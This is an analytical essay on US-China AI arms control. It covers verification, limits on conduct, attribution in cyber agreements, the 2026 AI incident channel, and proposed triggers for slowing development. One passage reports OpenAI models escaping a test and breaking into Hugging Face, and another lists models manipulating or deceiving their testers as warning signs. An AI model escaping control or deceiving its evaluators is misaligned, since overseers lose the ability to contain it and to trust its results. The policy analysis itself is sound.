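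Koonin also expects states to abandon burdensome commitments, as many have done with limits on greenhouse gases, and thinks democracies would comply visibly while authoritarian states cheated unseen. Better verification would weaken the objection about cheating, which assumes that verification fails, but not the one about abandoned commitments. Daley agrees that verification can't create a shared interest in restraint. Koonin further argues that doctors, farmers and others who benefit from AI would oppose lasting limits on developing it. A training cap would let them keep using existing models, which might soften their opposition, but they would get better ones more slowly.

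Koonin would accept narrow agreements on autonomous weapons that lack meaningful human control, AI that designs biological or chemical weapons, and AI-enabled attacks on nuclear command systems. He considers these easier to verify than a general treaty. For most of them, though, an inspector would have to learn what a model can do or how an army uses it, which is harder than counting chips. Screening DNA orders, which he offers as a template, avoids this difficulty because the supplier checks the order and nobody has to examine the AI that designed the sequence.

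## What can rivals agree on without inspecting capabilities?

Governments can also limit what each side does with a technology rather than what it holds. Instead of banning exploits that target electricity grids, two rivals could promise not to attack each other's grids. Each could keep its exploits, and neither would have to open its networks to inspectors, because a blackout would reveal a breach.

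The drawback is that the victim can respond only after the harm. That may be acceptable for something like commercial theft, where one breach does limited damage and punishing it may deter the next. It is much less acceptable if a single attack could cut off a country's power during a war.

### Attribution in place of inspection

When an agreement is broken, the victim has to work out who was responsible, which is easy for some agreements. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 set rules for how American and Soviet warships behaved near each other but did not limit how many ships either side had. If a Soviet destroyer cut across an American ship's bow, the American crew could see its flag. Cyberattacks are harder to trace because a hacker can work through computers in several other countries, so investigators have to compare the code, servers and choice of targets with those in earlier attacks.

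A promise not to attack deters a state only if

chance of attribution × cost of the response > gain from the attack

Suppose a stolen design is worth $100 million to the thief and the victim's sanctions would cost the thief $250 million. The sanctions deter theft only if the victim can attribute it more than 40% of the time. The chance of attribution plays the same role as τ, the chance of detection, in Coe and Vaynman's model, but it applies only to breaches that have already happened.

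Attribution also moves the disclosure problem from the accused state to the accuser. The best evidence may come from spying on the attackers, and publishing it would show them how they were caught. In December 2014 the FBI blamed North Korea for a destructive attack on Sony Pictures but held back some evidence to protect its sources, and several security specialists publicly doubted the conclusion. A government can retaliate without convincing outsiders, but it will find it harder to get allies to join in.

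### The 2015 pledge on commercial theft

On 25 September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither government would hack companies to steal trade secrets for the commercial benefit of its own firms, or knowingly support such theft. The pledge did not cover ordinary espionage. They also set up regular ministerial talks on cybercrime, with a hotline. American officials had been preparing sanctions in the weeks before Xi's visit, so China made the pledge under some pressure.

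The early evidence on compliance was mixed. The security company CrowdStrike reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese government tried to break into an American company the day after the pledge, and into several more over the next three weeks. But in June 2016 another security company, FireEye, reported a steep fall in break-ins by groups it believed were based in China. The fall had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge, so the pledge did not start it but may have prolonged it. FireEye suggested that Chinese military reforms, public exposure of Chinese hacking and American pressure had all contributed.

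By late 2018, American officials were openly accusing China of breaking the pledge. That December, the Justice Department charged two men with hacking companies around the world in association with China's Ministry of State Security. China denied the accusation. By then the two countries had begun a trade war, so China had less to lose by angering the United States further.

Better concealment may also explain some of the earlier decline. Security companies count only the break-ins they find, and a smaller number of skilled hackers could steal as much while being detected less often.

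The pledge also depended on the thief's purpose, which a victim can seldom see. Stealing a jet engine design by hacking would break the pledge if the files went to a manufacturer seeking a commercial edge, but arguably not if only the air force used them. The victim's network logs would look the same in both cases.

Even so, outsiders could monitor this agreement better than a ban on hacking tools. FireEye could track whether break-ins rose or fell on its customers' networks without access to any Chinese computer, while nobody has comparable data on how many exploits China holds.

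### The United Nations norms

In 2015 a group of experts from 20 governments, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on 11 voluntary norms for state behaviour in cyberspace. One asks states not to carry out or knowingly support cyber operations that intentionally damage critical infrastructure in breach of their obligations under international law. This comes close to a promise not to attack power grids. On 23 December that year, the UN General Assembly called on all members to be guided by the experts' report.

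The same day, hackers cut the power to more than 200,000 customers in Ukraine for several hours. Ukraine blamed Russia within days, but the United States did not charge the Russian officers it held responsible until October 2020. Russia denied involvement. The norm gave other governments a standard to cite when they condemned the attack, but it didn't prevent a second attack on the Ukrainian grid a year later.

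All UN members endorsed the norms in 2021, and they remain voluntary. In July 2025 the members agreed to replace a series of temporary working groups with a permanent forum, due to start in 2026. The forum gives governments a regular place to discuss the norms but has no inspectors and no power to rule on who carried out an attack.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed on AI

The two governments took a similar approach to AI in September 2026, during Xi's visit to Washington. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) both announced a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts, which are nearly identical. The American version uses the term "super intelligence", or SI, the Trump administration's preferred name for AI.

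In a speech on 10 November, Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said he wanted the channel to carry rapid warnings of serious incidents, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*. The dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before release and how to keep humans in charge of them. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* reported that the promised November round had not yet taken place, and that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* had warned in July that leaders' support without capable agencies behind it would produce "a channel rather than a process".

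The Chinese and US militaries met separately in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communication. China's defence ministry said they talked about avoiding misunderstanding and miscalculation, according to Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026).

Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi said the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. Trump rejected global regulation of AI, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

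Bessent went further than the Chinese account, which doesn't mention military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the agreement both as "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" and as "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A program that picks targets on its own during a battle already under way might violate the first version but not the second. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the agreement will work.

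Rivals can usually detect a breach of a limit on conduct from its effects, but this would not work for a ban on letting software launch missiles. A missile does the same damage whether an officer or software launches it. To find out which it was, the other side would have to see inside the command system, and no armed force is likely to allow that.

### Confidence-building, not arms control

In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Erica Lonergan (2026) argues that the dialogue and the channel in the September agreement are confidence-building measures rather than arms control. Such measures are voluntary steps that make rivals less opaque to each other and help them communicate, so that an accident is less likely to start a conflict. Lonergan, who co-wrote the 2018 article on cyber arms control as Erica Borghard, points out that the dialogue and the channel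 restrain neither side's AI development, leave the balance of power between them unchanged, and include no verification or enforcement.

In her account, each government wants to win the AI race but fears some of the results, above all AI's influence on decisions about nuclear weapons. They had already agreed in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use those weapons. China also worries that AI may threaten the Communist Party's hold on power, a concern Washington doesn't share. A confidence-building measure suits both governments because neither has to slow down.

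A warning channel could help most where attribution is too slow. The White House took seven months to publicly blame North Korea for WannaCry. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) cites American and Chinese experts who say that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, Washington or Beijing might have only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked. A text published by Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing, warns that the two powers could easily mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for deliberate escalation.

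The OpenAI models that escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face show how this might happen. If they had broken into a Chinese company instead, Chinese investigators would have traced the attack to an American laboratory. American officials could have called quickly to explain that nobody had ordered it.

But a government behind a deliberate attack could make the same call. The Chinese side would have to judge the explanation by what came with it, such as the escaped models' activity logs or an offer to help repair the damage. Sharing the logs might expose the laboratory's methods, and reporting an incident early means admitting that a model got out of control. So each government has reasons to stay silent about an accident the other hasn't noticed.

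### Agreeing when to brake

An agreement could also require action before harm occurs. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes that the two governments agree on warning signs and on which development work must slow or stop when they appear. Her examples include AI doing much more AI research on its own, models getting better at manipulating their tests, and unusual increases in computing power. Wagman, who formerly led Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, accepts that perfect verification is impossible. She wants cheating to be detectable and the consequences serious enough that both sides do better by complying.

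This would remove the main weakness of a conduct limit, but it would also bring inspection back. A rival can sometimes see from outside that a company is building a much larger data centre. But to learn that the company's models have begun to deceive their testers, or that they now do half of its research, the rival would need reports from inside the company and some reason to believe them.

On 24 November, five days after the Shenzhen meeting, twelve researchers from China and Western countries published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026), a paper on how to get such assurance. It starts by turning broad goals into concrete claims that someone could check. "AI stays under human control" is too vague to check, but a claim that a particular cluster has done no training run above 10^26 FLOP is at least specific enough.

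Shih and colleagues then discuss three complementary approaches to verification, which they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. These labels seem to fit methods already proposed for checking compute, such as inspector visits, zero-knowledge proofs and monitoring equipment in data centres. They say the methods vary in maturity, and that more research, testing and contact with officials and industry are needed to find out which arrangements would be practical and acceptable to both countries. They also consider how the two countries could develop verification tools that both would trust.

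Bucknall and Siddiqui (2025), a paper on which areas of AI safety suit cooperation between rivals, cites the Joint Verification Experiment as a Cold War precedent. In 1988, American scientists measured a Soviet nuclear test at the Soviet test site, and Soviet scientists measured an American one in Nevada. Each side could compare the other's instruments with its own before deciding whether to rely on them. A treaty limiting the size of underground tests, signed in 1974, came into force in 1990 with new rules for measuring their size.

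An AI version of the 1988 experiment could begin with a small cluster running an open-weight model, so neither country would risk its secrets. One team could try to hide a training run while the other looked for it. That would test the equipment before either government had accepted a limit. But the 1988 experiment served a treaty whose parties had already agreed on a limit, and the United States and China have not agreed on one for AI.

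### Pressure for a deal

Better verification tools don't give a government a reason to accept limits. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that China will refuse any deal to pace AI that leaves it permanently in second place. They want the United States to be ready to threaten "throttling" (measures to hold China back) and to give up that threat in exchange for a mutual slowdown.

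Suppose, with invented numbers, that China assigns a value of 10 to an unrestricted race, 8 to a cap that lets it catch up, and 5 to a freeze that keeps it in second place. It will choose to race. If throttling would cut the value of the race to 6, China does better to accept the cap, but it will still refuse the freeze. The threat of throttling therefore works only alongside terms China will accept, and the United States would have to give up some of its lead to offer them. It must also ease the pressure if China complies, since otherwise China gains nothing by signing.

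The 2015 pledge gives this argument some support, because it too followed a threat of economic penalties. But American officials were calling it broken three years later, a warning that pressure may persuade a government to sign without removing the temptation to cheat.

Restrictions on advanced chips are the obvious way to slow Chinese AI, but they may become less effective over time. In November Bessent said that Chinese buyers were ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips because they were trying to build their own, though he thought they were probably many years behind.

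### Restraint without an agreement

Companies can also restrain themselves without waiting for a treaty. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, argue that AI laboratories can now alter global security faster than states can write rules, partly by deciding whether and how to release models.

Anthropic and OpenAI faced such a decision in late 2026. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December, the companies say the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and pose no immediate threat to the public. Newer standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, are unaffected.

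The companies restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and withheld their methods. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They announced no pause in testing. They argue that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, and that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

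Anthropic had published its attack on HAWK in full, but nobody was using HAWK. Here the affected cryptography is in use, and fixing it means replacing the algorithm wherever it runs. The two companies have brought their own switch forward by years and still expect it to last into the first half of 2027. A mathematical weakness may therefore perish much more slowly than an ordinary exploit, which gives the companies a good reason for secrecy. The secrecy also leaves outsiders with little to check:

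| What the companies say | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|
| They have restricted access to the findings | Nothing, unless the findings leak |
| They are not publishing their methods | That no publication has appeared, but not who has received the methods privately |
| They are adding safeguards to commercial and internal models | Whether the public models refuse such requests, but nothing about the internal ones |
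| They are moving their own systems to the new standards | Which encryption their public servers offer, but not what they use internally |

Outsiders can't judge the size of the danger either. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that the companies named no affected algorithm. On 2 December the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. The same day, it and two other federal bodies said jointly that they saw no immediate and widespread threat. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that a week of conflicting warnings rattled markets.

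A rival government has a further reason to worry, because the companies reported the weaknesses to the US government, whose NSA breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones. Chinese officials can't tell whether the agency is using the findings against them. The American warning should reassure them a little, because it urged users to move to the new standards, and the NSA can't use these weaknesses against systems that have moved. But messages the agency has already recorded will stay vulnerable however quickly China changes its encryption.
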